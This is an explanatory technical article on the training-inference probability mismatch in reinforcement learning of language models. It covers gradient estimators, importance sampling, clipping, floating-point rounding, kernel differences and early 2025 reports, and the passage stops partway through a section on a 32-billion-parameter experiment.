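# Numerical mismatch between inference engines and trainers in reinforcement learning of language models

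## Sampling with one program and training with another

Reinforcement learning is now a standard late stage in training large language models. A model generates answers to a set of tasks, a scoring program rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the better ones more likely. Most current systems split this work between two programs. The sampler generates the answers, using an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang that was built to serve models to users at high speed. The trainer, an engine such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients, which determine how the weights should change. Both programs hold the same weights and mathematically evaluate the same function, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch.

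The usual learning rules assume that the text was sampled from the same distribution whose gradient the trainer computes. With two engines this is only approximately true, and since 2025 several research groups have linked the remaining error to training runs that lose accuracy or collapse. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) notes that the classic reinforcement learning textbooks, which predate the problem, do not cover differences between the trainer's and sampler's token probabilities.

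### The loop and its two engines

A language model reads a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text produces a response. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model in this role the policy.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of one round of training, which form a loop. The sampler receives a batch of prompts and generates several responses, called rollouts, to each. A reward function then scores every rollout. It may use a program to check a mathematical answer or run a unit test, or a second model to judge the response. The trainer computes a gradient from the scores and updates the weights. The sampler then receives the new weights,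 a step called weight synchronisation, and the next round begins with fresh rollouts because the old ones came from the model before the update.

Generating the rollouts is the slow part of training because the sampler has to run the network once for each new token, whereas the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, estimates the time for a typical batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each. On one H100 GPU, vLLM produces roughly 6,300 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,200 with a 32-billion-parameter model. If each response is 2,000 tokens long, the 512 rollouts take about 3 minutes with the smaller model and 14 minutes with the larger one. At 32,000 tokens, a length reasoning models do reach, they take 45 minutes and 3.7 hours. Gholipour and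 colleagues found that rollout took 49% of the training step time on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, and they cite earlier measurements from 70% to over 90%.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that frameworks such as verl generate text with a highly optimised inference engine to raise throughput, and train with a separate backend. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes one such framework, attributes vLLM's speed to continuous batching, in which a new request takes over a slot as soon as an old one finishes, and to PagedAttention, which stores the model's working memory of the text in small blocks. Training requires many GPUs to compute in lockstep and exchange partial results, and it divides the model among GPUs differently. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind verl, treats converting the weights between the two layouts as a distinct source of overhead and reports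 that its method saved 11.7 seconds per transition on average. By 2026, vLLM had a programming interface for this transfer (vLLM, 2026). One call prepares the sampler's workers, another sends the weights, whole or in pieces, and a last one does any finishing work, which can include rounding the weights to a coarser format.

In some systems, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer computes, so rollouts come from weights a few updates old. This policy lag differs from the numerical mismatch, though the two often occur together. In other systems, the sampler and trainer wait for each other. *RollPacker* (2025) also calls this synchronous arrangement "on-policy training", since the newest weights generate every response. Waiting removes the lag but not the mismatch. Gholipour and colleagues note that the two engines may compute different probabilities for the same response even at zero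 lag. Whether synchronous training counts as "on-policy" therefore depends on what the learning rule requires.

### What the gradient formula assumes

Let p(y) be the probability that the trainer's copy of the model gives to a whole response y, and R(y) the reward for that response. For a given prompt, training tries to raise the expected reward

J = Σ p(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is Σ R(y) ∇p(y). Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. The way round this is an identity from calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, which gives

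∇J = Σ p(y) · R(y) ∇log p(y) = E_p[ R(y) ∇log p(y) ].

Here E_p means the average over responses drawn from p. Each term is weighted by p(y), so the sum can be estimated by drawing responses from p, computing R(y) ∇log p(y) for each, and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the trainer can work token by token. In lecture slides, Lambert describes the formula as finding the direction that makes each token more likely, then scaling that direction by how good the outcome was.

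The trainer never multiplies by p(y). It relies on the sampling to supply that factor, by producing each response as often as p says. If the responses come from another distribution q, the same procedure converges on

Σ q(y) · R(y) ∇log p(y),

and in general this is not the gradient of J or of anything else one would wish to maximise. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the distribution being differentiated, and off-policy when they come from any other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common algorithms as using recently generated samples. Recency is a good approximation to the condition, but the condition itself concerns distributions.

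Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and a response is one token long. The trainer's distribution p gives each token a probability of 0.5. The sampler's distribution q gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, a far larger gap than real engines usually show. A single weight z sets the preference between the two tokens. Raising z increases log p(A) at a rate of 0.5 and decreases log p(B) at the same rate. Both responses earn a reward of 1, so the average update should be zero. Samples from p give 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, but samples from q give 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The update pushes the model towards A only because the sampler draws A too often.

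Real systems are in the second situation. Yao and colleagues set the intended update beside the one that the software performs, which in the present notation reads

θ ← θ + η · E_q[ R(y) ∇log p(y) ],

with θ for the weights and η for the step size. The samples come from the inference engine's distribution q; the gradient is that of the training engine's log p.

The token log-ratio δ is log p minus log q, where p and q are the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to the token the sampler drew, with the same preceding text and the same weights. The mismatch ratio k is p/q, which equals e^δ. If δ is 0.01, the trainer gives the token a probability about 1% higher than the sampler did. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines δ and follows it along one sentence that Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote about a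 competition problem. The two engines nearly agree at most positions, but at one position the sampler's first choice was the word "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break, with a probability of about 0.56. In a training run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of δ stayed small in every batch, but the largest values came close to 1. When δ has a size of 1, one engine gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

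### Reweighting the sampler's responses

Statistics has a standard remedy for samples from the wrong distribution. Importance sampling multiplies each sample by the ratio of the probability it should have had to the probability it did have:

E_q[ (p(y)/q(y)) · R(y) ∇log p(y) ] = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇J.

Dividing by q cancels the factor of q that sampling introduces. The cancellation is exact as long as the sampler gives nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the trainer. In the toy case, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average update becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, which removes the false push towards A.

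The weights add variance to the gradient estimate, and the variance grows with response length. The weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios k of its tokens. For two-token responses in the toy case, AA has a weight of 0.69 and BB one of 1.56, already a wider spread than for one token. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 at every token, which multiplies to about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. Weights that large must be rare, because the weights under q always average exactly 1, so a few responses have enormous weights while a great many have weights close to zero. A batch of a few hundred rollouts will either miss the heavily weighted responses or include one that dominates the gradient.

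Effective sample size puts a number on this loss. For n samples with weights w it is the fraction

(Σw)² / (n Σw²),

which is 1 when all the weights are equal and 1/n when a single sample carries everything. The toy case gives 0.96 for one token. If the same two distributions applied independently at each of 100 positions, the figure would be 0.96 to the hundredth power, or about 0.017, so that 1,000 responses would inform the gradient about as well as 17. Li's documentation tracks the same thing through the chi-squared divergence, the mean squared weight minus 1; for large samples the effective sample size is 1 divided by 1 plus that divergence.

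Real mismatch is much smaller per token, but reasoning responses are much longer. Suppose δ is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 tokens the errors partly cancel, and the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1. The effective sample size is then about 0.37. If the errors tend to have the same sign, they add up and do far more damage. Practical methods therefore accept some bias to get less extreme weights, most simply by capping the ratio.

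Importance sampling also corrects only the gradient. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the corrected update improves the weights for the trainer's distribution p, but the model is deployed on an inference engine, which samples from q. The best weights under p are not necessarily the best under q, a problem they call the deployment gap.

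### Advantages and the clipped ratio

Practical algorithms do not multiply by the raw reward. They use the advantage, the reward minus a baseline that represents what one would have expected for that prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since the average of ∇log p under p is zero, and it reduces the variance a good deal. (That average is zero only under p. Under q it generally is not, which is exactly how the toy update went wrong.)

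Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without one. It takes the G responses that the sampler wrote to the same prompt and centres their rewards on the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant).

If 2 of 8 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token of the correct responses an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the others about −0.58. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that Qi and colleagues use, omit the division. When all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. Subtracting the mean would therefore have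 removed the false gradient in the toy case, where both answers earned the same reward. Off-policy samples can still bias the gradient when rewards differ. If only A earns a reward, the true gradient is 0.25, but the sampler's draws give 0.24, even with their mean reward as the baseline.

PPO and GRPO differ from plain REINFORCE in a further way that matters for the mismatch. REINFORCE spends a batch of rollouts on one update. Because rollouts are expensive, PPO and GRPO usually cut the batch into smaller pieces and take a gradient step on each. After the first step the weights have moved, and the remaining rollouts are slightly out of date. The algorithms keep account of this movement with the update ratio

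r = (trainer's probability at the current weights) / (trainer's probability at the weights that wrote the rollout)

and maximise, for each token,

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where the clip function holds r between the two bounds and ε, according to Li, is typically 0.2. Consider a token with a positive advantage. The objective rewards raising its probability until r reaches 1.2; beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller one, it is flat, and the token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage drops out in the same way once r falls below 0.8. The clip keeps any one batch from moving the model too far.

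The denominator of r, the old probability, can come from either the trainer or the sampler. In recomputation, the trainer runs the finished rollouts through its own copy of the model before the first training step and stores the resulting probabilities. This requires an additional forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the extra pass is a quarter of the trainer's total work, and Qi and colleagues put the overhead at about 25%. In bypass, the trainer skips that pass and uses the probabilities that the sampler logged during generation.

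The choice between recomputation and bypass changes the quantity that the algorithm clips. Under recomputation the ratio is r, which starts at 1 for every token however far apart the engines are, so the mismatch has no effect on clipping. Under bypass the ratio is the current p divided by the old q, which equals r × k. A token with k = 1.25 and a positive advantage therefore exceeds the upper bound of 1.2 before the weights have moved, and it contributes nothing to the gradient. Li regards recomputation with no further correction as an outright implementation mistake, because it treats the trainer's old probabilities as though the trainer had done the sampling. Li's decoupled mode keeps the recomputed ratio for clipping and multiplies the objective by a separate weight k. It also allows rollouts from older weights, in which case the separate weight covers both policy lag and mismatch.

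### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Anyone who runs such a system will want one number for how far apart the engines are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ),

the average, over what the sampler writes, of how much more probable the sampler found it than the trainer does. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For whole responses an exact calculation is out of reach, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes, so practitioners estimate it from the sampled tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared several formulas that need only the two probabilities of the sampled item. Two of them recur throughout the literature on the mismatch:

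K1 = −log k = −δ
K3 = (k − 1) − log k = e^δ − 1 − δ

K1 applies the definition of the divergence to one sample. It is right on average, but a single value can be negative, which the divergence never is. K3 adds the term k − 1. This term introduces no bias, because k averages 1 under q, and it keeps K3 from ever being negative, because a logarithm always lies on or below its tangent line. In the toy case the true divergence is 0.020. K1 gives +0.182 for A and −0.223 for B, which are roughly ten times too large and cancel only on average. K3 gives 0.016 and 0.027. Schulman tested both estimators on two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.42 times for K3. With the curves further apart, at a divergence of 0.5, the factors were 2 and 1.7. K3 therefore helps most when the two distributions are close, as they normally are for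 two engines with the same weights.

Both formulas have limits as measures of mismatch. K1 values of opposite sign can cancel across a batch and hide large disagreements. K3 is roughly δ²/2 for small δ, so its values add up rather than cancel, but an average over millions of tokens can still hide a handful on which the engines differ greatly. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution named as their source. Libraries also apply the same two formulas to the update ratio r. The result then measures how far training has moved the model, and it can stay near zero while the engines disagree.

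### Number formats

The mismatch begins with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, as in scientific notation but in base two. The exponent bits set the range, which is how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits set the precision, which is how close together neighbouring numbers lie. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number. The two common 16-bit formats use half the memory and divide their bits differently between exponent and mantissa, as Qi and colleagues describe.

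| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest normal and largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁴ | 1.00098 |

BF16 became the standard for training large models because it has the range of FP32, so tiny gradients do not vanish and large values do not overflow. But its steps are coarse. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so any result that falls between them is rounded to one or the other. FP16 has steps eight times finer but a much narrower range.

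The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. A language model computes a raw score for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For scores between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so moving one token's score by a single step changes its odds against any other token by a factor of e^0.125, or about 1.13. In FP16, one step changes them by a factor of 1.016. An engine can compute these scores in FP32, but their inputs have already been rounded in each of dozens of layers.

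The number format hardly matters for answering questions. Qi and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and it scored 62.35 in BF16, 63.10 in FP16 and 62.42 in FP32. But even when a format is good enough to serve a model, two programs using it can compute different probabilities for the same token, because each orders its additions differently and so rounds at different points. The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A rounding error in the router's scores can change which experts process the token.

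## How identical weights give different probabilities

A language model's computation consists mostly of long sums. To compute one number in a layer's output, the GPU multiplies thousands of numbers from the previous layer by their weights and adds up the products. The order of the additions can change the total because the GPU rounds along the way.

### Rounded addition

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). For example, BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.003 twice more still gives 1. Adding the three small numbers together first gives about 0.009, and 1 plus 0.009 rounds to 1.0078.

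The order of addition changes the result more in coarser formats. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. In BF16 one order gives 1.0078 and the other gives 1, while in FP32 the two totals are identical. In another of their examples, reordering 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 changes the final bits of the sum even in FP32. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

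GPU routines for matrix multiplication usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they write out the result. This makes disagreements rarer but does not remove them. For example, 1 and 1.0078 are neighboring BF16 values, and the halfway point between them is 1.00390625. If two orders of addition give 1.0039061 and 1.0039064, the totals round to 1 and 1.0078, which makes the difference between them about 26,000 times larger.

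### What changes the order

A GPU does not add up a long sum from left to right. The kernel, as programmers call a routine that runs on the GPU, cuts the matrices into tiles, hands the tiles to many processors at once, and combines their partial totals. The fastest way to cut them depends on the shape of the input, so many kernels choose their tile sizes according to how many tokens they have to process. As a result, the numbers computed for one prompt can depend on how many other requests share its batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab with tracing the varying outputs of inference engines to this dependence in 2025. Each kernel may be perfectly deterministic, but an engine with continuous batching changes the batch size all the time. (Batch-invariant kernels, which vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026)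 uses, fix the calculation so that neither the size nor the contents of the batch affect it.)

The order of addition can also vary in attention, the step in which a token draws on the text before it. Generation processes only one new token at a time, which is too little work to fill a GPU. Attention kernels therefore often split the earlier text into pieces, process these in parallel and add up the partial results, and the number of pieces affects the order of addition. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to switch this splitting off in VeXact, a sampler built to match its trainer exactly. Tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix among several GPUs, also regroups the sum. Each GPU totals its own share before the shares are combined, so two GPUs and four GPUs add in different orders.

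The sampler and trainer would differ in these respects even if they ran the same kernels because, as Marek and Ryabinin point out, token-by-token generation and parallel training give the kernels inputs of different shapes. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) documents the effect in models with 8-bit integer weights. Scoring a finished text in one pass produced different rounding errors from generating it step by step, so the position where two kernels first disagreed differed between the two modes.

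Yuan and colleagues measured how often such details change a model's output. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the problems of the MATH500 benchmark and always took the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time. They did this on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The setups produced different responses to more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and to 2.2% in FP32. Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two and, less intuitively, more with small batches than with large ones.

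In another test in the same paper, Yuan and colleagues kept the weights in BF16 but converted each one to FP32 just before use, so that all the arithmetic ran in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of the responses then diverged. The disagreement between setups therefore comes from rounding the intermediate results. Storing the weights in BF16 doesn't cause it, because every setup reads the same stored weights.

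The 90% figure needs care when applied to reinforcement learning, because each setup in the experiment wrote its own text, and a single changed token can change the rest of a response. A trainer scores text that the sampler has already written, so a disagreement at one token does not change the words that follow. The experiment shows that most long responses contain at least one place where rounding can change the model's first choice, but it does not measure how far apart the probabilities are.

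### Different kernels and different places to round

In practice the two engines seldom run the same kernels. Inference engines use libraries tuned for generation, some of which don't support training. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compares vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supplies the model code for many trainers. To prepare the inputs to attention, vLLM runs one merged matrix multiplication, while Transformers may run three separate ones. Marek and Ryabinin add that two independent codebases can each contain hard-to-detect bugs that make their outputs subtly different. These differences don't come from rounding, so higher precision would not remove them.

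Inference engines also gain speed through kernel fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. Separate kernels usually store each intermediate result in BF16, and the next kernel reads it back. A fused kernel can hold the result in FP32 until it has finished the last operation. Let f and g be two successive operations and R rounding to BF16. Separate kernels compute

R(g(R(f(x)))),

and a fused kernel computes

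R(g(f(x))).

Suppose that f returns 1.003 and g multiplies by 3. Separate kernels round 1.003 to 1 before multiplying, so they return 3. The fused kernel multiplies the unrounded 1.003, gets 3.009 and rounds it to 3.0156. Both results are BF16 numbers, and both engines run the model in BF16. Ke and colleagues use the term "rounding-location mismatch" for a difference in where engines round intermediate values in a calculation.

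In the Qwen2 and Qwen3 models, vLLM's fused kernels keep intermediate results in FP32 in three places where the trainer's separate operations round them. The first is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The second is SwiGLU, which multiplies one set of values by a transformed version of another in each layer. The third is the step that adds a layer's output to the network's running state and then rescales the result with RMSNorm.

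To measure how much rounding locations contribute, Ke and colleagues generated 512 responses with vLLM and varied where the trainer rounded when computing their probabilities, keeping the weights fixed. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the KL divergence was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per token with the default rounding and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when the trainer kept FP32 intermediates in all three places, a reduction of 25.5%. The reduction was 9.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Most of the divergence therefore had other causes, though they report training runs in which this partial alignment prevented collapse. Using FP32 for SwiGLU alone raised the divergence by 11% in Qwen3-8B-Base, possibly because errors from different places had partly cancelled.

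Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared several causes on one model by changing one factor at a time. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 short questions and recorded the logits, or raw scores, for every possible first token of the answer.

| Change | Largest shift in any logit, mean over prompts | Mean KL divergence | Prompts with a new top token |
|---|---|---|---|
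| Separate to fused attention, FP32 | 0.00006 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 of 500 |
| FP32 to BF16, Transformers | 0.257 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 of 500 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, vLLM, BF16 | 0.278 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 of 500 |
| Transformers to vLLM, BF16, batch of 1 | 0.277 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 5 of 500 |
| Separate to fused attention, BF16 | 2.08 | 8.1 × 10⁻² | 40 of 500 |

The first and last rows show the same software change. Its effect is negligible in FP32 but about 34,000 times larger in BF16, because unfused attention rounds the whole table of attention weights before using it. Transformers uses fused attention by default, so this case doesn't affect most trainers.

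The middle rows are surprisingly similar. Changing the batch size within vLLM moved the logits as much as replacing Transformers with vLLM did. The effects did not add up when the engine and the batch size were changed together, which gave a mean shift of 0.270. Almost any change to how a BF16 model runs seems to produce a new set of rounding errors of roughly the same size. Randomness between runs had no visible effect in this experiment, since every setup gave identical logits when Wu and Xu reran 25 of the prompts. Other systems are less repeatable. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting vLLM left 93.7% of one model's output records bit-identical, but only 6.7% of another's.

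### A change of expert

A tiny rounding error can have a large effect in a mixture-of-experts model if it changes which experts the router selects. Suppose a layer uses the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth and ninth highest scores are 2.016 and 2.000, which are neighbouring numbers in BF16. If rounding in the trainer raises the lower score by two BF16 steps, the ninth expert replaces the eighth. The trainer then sends the token through an expert that the sampler did not use, and computes gradients for weights that took no part in producing the token.

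When a rounding error causes a layer to select a different expert, the change in the output depends on how different the two experts are and how much weight the layer gives them, however small the error was. In most other operations, a smaller error produces a smaller change. A model with 48 layers that select experts makes 384,000 selections while it writes 8,000 tokens, so even if rounding altered only one in 10,000 of them, a response of that length would contain about 38 altered selections. These also affect later tokens, because attention uses the results of earlier ones.

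### From a hidden layer to a probability

A value in a hidden layer may be 1 in one engine and 1.0078 in the other. The following layers multiply it by weights, add it to other values and round again. The difference disappears if both versions round to the same number, but grows to a full rounding step if they fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. Each layer holds thousands of values, and some of the differences reach the last layer, which turns the final values into logits.

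Suppose a difference of 0.0078 reaches the last layer, which multiplies it by 4 when computing one token's logit. That logit might then be 20.05 in one engine and 20.08 in the other. BF16 numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so if both engines store logits in BF16, they round these values to 20 and 20.125. If the only plausible alternative is a token with a logit of 20, the original token has a probability of 0.5 in one engine and 0.531 in the other, which gives a token log-ratio δ of about 0.06.

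An example from Yuan and colleagues looks very much like this. Where two runs of the same model diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the second. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run is 1.133, or e^0.125, and 0.125 is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second run the two words are tied. The other words listed in the paper keep the same odds relative to "have", up to rounding in the printed figures. All the numbers therefore fit a single change, a one-step drop in the logit of "know".

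How much a logit error changes the log probability depends on how likely the token already is. The log probability of a token v is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits,

log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ e^{z(u)},

so a small error ε in z(v) alone changes log p(v) by about (1 − p(v)) × ε. A drop of 0.125 in the logit lowers the log probability by about 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.99, by 0.06 at a probability of 0.5, and by 0.12 at 0.01. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, prove a bound on the mismatch with the same factor of 1 − p. Tokens that the model is sure of hardly move, while unlikely ones can take the full error.

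Wu and Xu derive limits that hold when all the logits change at once. Let s be the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the mismatch ratio k then lies between e^−s and e^s, and the KL divergence is at most s²/8. The most likely token cannot change unless s is at least as large as its lead over the runner-up. In their data, the top token changed between FP32 and the ordinary 16-bit setups with fused attention only on prompts where that lead was below 0.25, which were 39 of the 500.

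People who read only a model's answers rarely notice the mismatch because it seldom changes them. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, moving two models from Transformers to vLLM in BF16 left 6.3% and 2.1% of the records bit-identical, but changed only 8 and 13 of 2,400 decisions. The mismatch affects a policy gradient more because the gradient is computed from the probabilities themselves.

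### One sentence, token by token

The mismatch is uneven across the tokens of the sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists the log probabilities of eight consecutive tokens from that sentence, converted here to probabilities.

| Token | Sampler | Trainer | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.001 |
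| problem | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
| states | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.000 |
| that | 0.500 | 0.437 | −0.133 |
| there | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| exist | 0.970 | 0.963 | −0.008 |
| real | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The values of δ add up to −0.140, and "that" accounts for 95% of the total. The trainer's most likely token, the colon and line break, had a probability of 0.56, which together with the probability of "that" leaves about 0.001 for all other tokens. If the remainder was equally small in the sampler, the two tokens were practically tied there, and the trainer's calculation separated their logits by 0.25, or two BF16 steps. Uncertainty makes a disagreement possible but does not guarantee one, since the model was less sure of "states" than of "exist", yet the two engines' probabilities for "states" matched to three decimal places.

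Most tokens in such a text resemble "there" or "numbers", so the average is low, but a few exceptions determine the maximum. By Wu and Xu's limit, a δ with a magnitude close to 1, as in the Qwen3-1.7B training run, requires two logits to move by about 1 or more relative to each other. For logits between 16 and 32, a movement of 1 is eight BF16 steps. Across Wu and Xu's 500 prompts, the largest shift of any single logit between FP32 and BF16 with fused attention was 0.85, so a relative movement of about 1 is plausible but rare. A training batch of long responses contains enough tokens for such movements to occur regularly.

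A larger share of tokens is affected where the model has several reasonable options. When Wu and Xu sampled first tokens from vLLM in BF16 and scored them in FP32, k differed from 1 by more than 5% for 11.5% of the tokens, by more than 10% for 2.9%, and by more than 20% for 0.23%. The first token of an answer usually has more reasonable options than most, so these percentages would probably be lower over a long calculation.

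### Errors over a whole response

The values of δ, measured in nats (a difference of 1 nat is a factor of e), add up along a response. If δ were 0.001 at every one of 8,000 tokens, the total would be 8 nats, and the two engines' probabilities for the response would differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. If the errors were instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, they would mostly cancel, and the total would have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √8,000 ≈ 1.8 nats, a factor of about 6. A steady bias can therefore change a response's probability more than random errors 20 times its size.

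Real errors have a mean below zero. The ratio k averages 1 over the sampler's choices, and if numbers that average 1 vary at all, their logarithms have a negative average. For small errors, the mean is below zero by half the variance. A standard deviation of 0.02 shifts the mean by only 0.0002 per token, but this adds up to 1.6 nats over 8,000 tokens. A difference in confidence between the engines also produces errors that mostly share a sign. Most sampled tokens have high probability, so a trainer that spreads its probability slightly more widely than the sampler gives most of them a slightly lower probability. An autumn 2026 analysis of log-odds examines biases of this type.

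Multiplying the measured KL divergence, the average of −δ per token, by a response's length also gives the expected total for the response. Ke and colleagues measured 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per token for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which comes to 5.2 nats over 8,000 tokens. For a response with that total, the trainer's probability is nearly 190 times lower than the sampler's, though both use the same weights.

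## First reports and truncated importance sampling, June to August 2025

In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that a mismatch of this kind had held back a training run. Its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts reasoning model that combines the usual softmax attention with lightning attention, a variant that needs less compute for long texts. During reinforcement learning, the trainer and the sampler computed noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, and the reward did not increase.

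### MiniMax-M1 and the output layer

The developers plotted each sampled token's probability in one engine against its probability in the other. If the engines had agreed, every point would have been on the diagonal. The report gives the Pearson correlation as "approximately 0.9x", where 1 would mean that the points formed a perfect straight line.

They then compared the engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer, or LM head. The values there were unusually large, and BF16 rounds large numbers coarsely. Between 64 and 128, for example, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, and a change of 0.5 in one logit changes a token's odds by a factor of about 1.65. After the developers switched the output layer to FP32, the correlation rose to "0.99x" and stayed there throughout training, and the reward began to increase.

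Correlation can hide large relative differences between small probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.002 in the sampler and 0.001 in the trainer lies very close to the diagonal, yet its mismatch ratio k is 0.5. The evidence that the mismatch caused the stalled reward is also limited to a before-and-after observation on one model. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the problem had not appeared in smaller dense models with softmax attention, but this does not show whether size, experts or lightning attention was responsible.

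In October, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported a controlled comparison of a dense 8-billion-parameter model trained with and without FP32 at the output layer of both engines. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems during training. The estimated ceiling, where the curve flattens, was 0.52 without FP32 and 0.61 with it. Three repeated runs of their final recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs if the baseline varies about as much.

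The gain depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues removed FP32 from the complete ScaleRL recipe and trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours, and the removal made little difference. FP32 did help when they trained Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss function is one likely reason for the small effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. ScaleRL multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's current probability divided by the sampler's old one, with a cap on the ratio, so it already corrects for part of the mismatch. The baseline applied PPO-style clipping to the same ratio, which can remove a token from the gradient when the engines assign it different probabilities. The experiment does not separate this explanation from others, since higher precision in the output layer also makes the trainer's gradients more exact.

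### A 32-billion-parameter model on two engines

On 5 August 2025, Yao and colleagues published *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, a post that presented the mismatch as a general consequence of training with two engines. In their main example, they trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with ordinary attention, on 32 H100 GPUs, using vLLM for sampling and FSDP for training. The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further before clipping.

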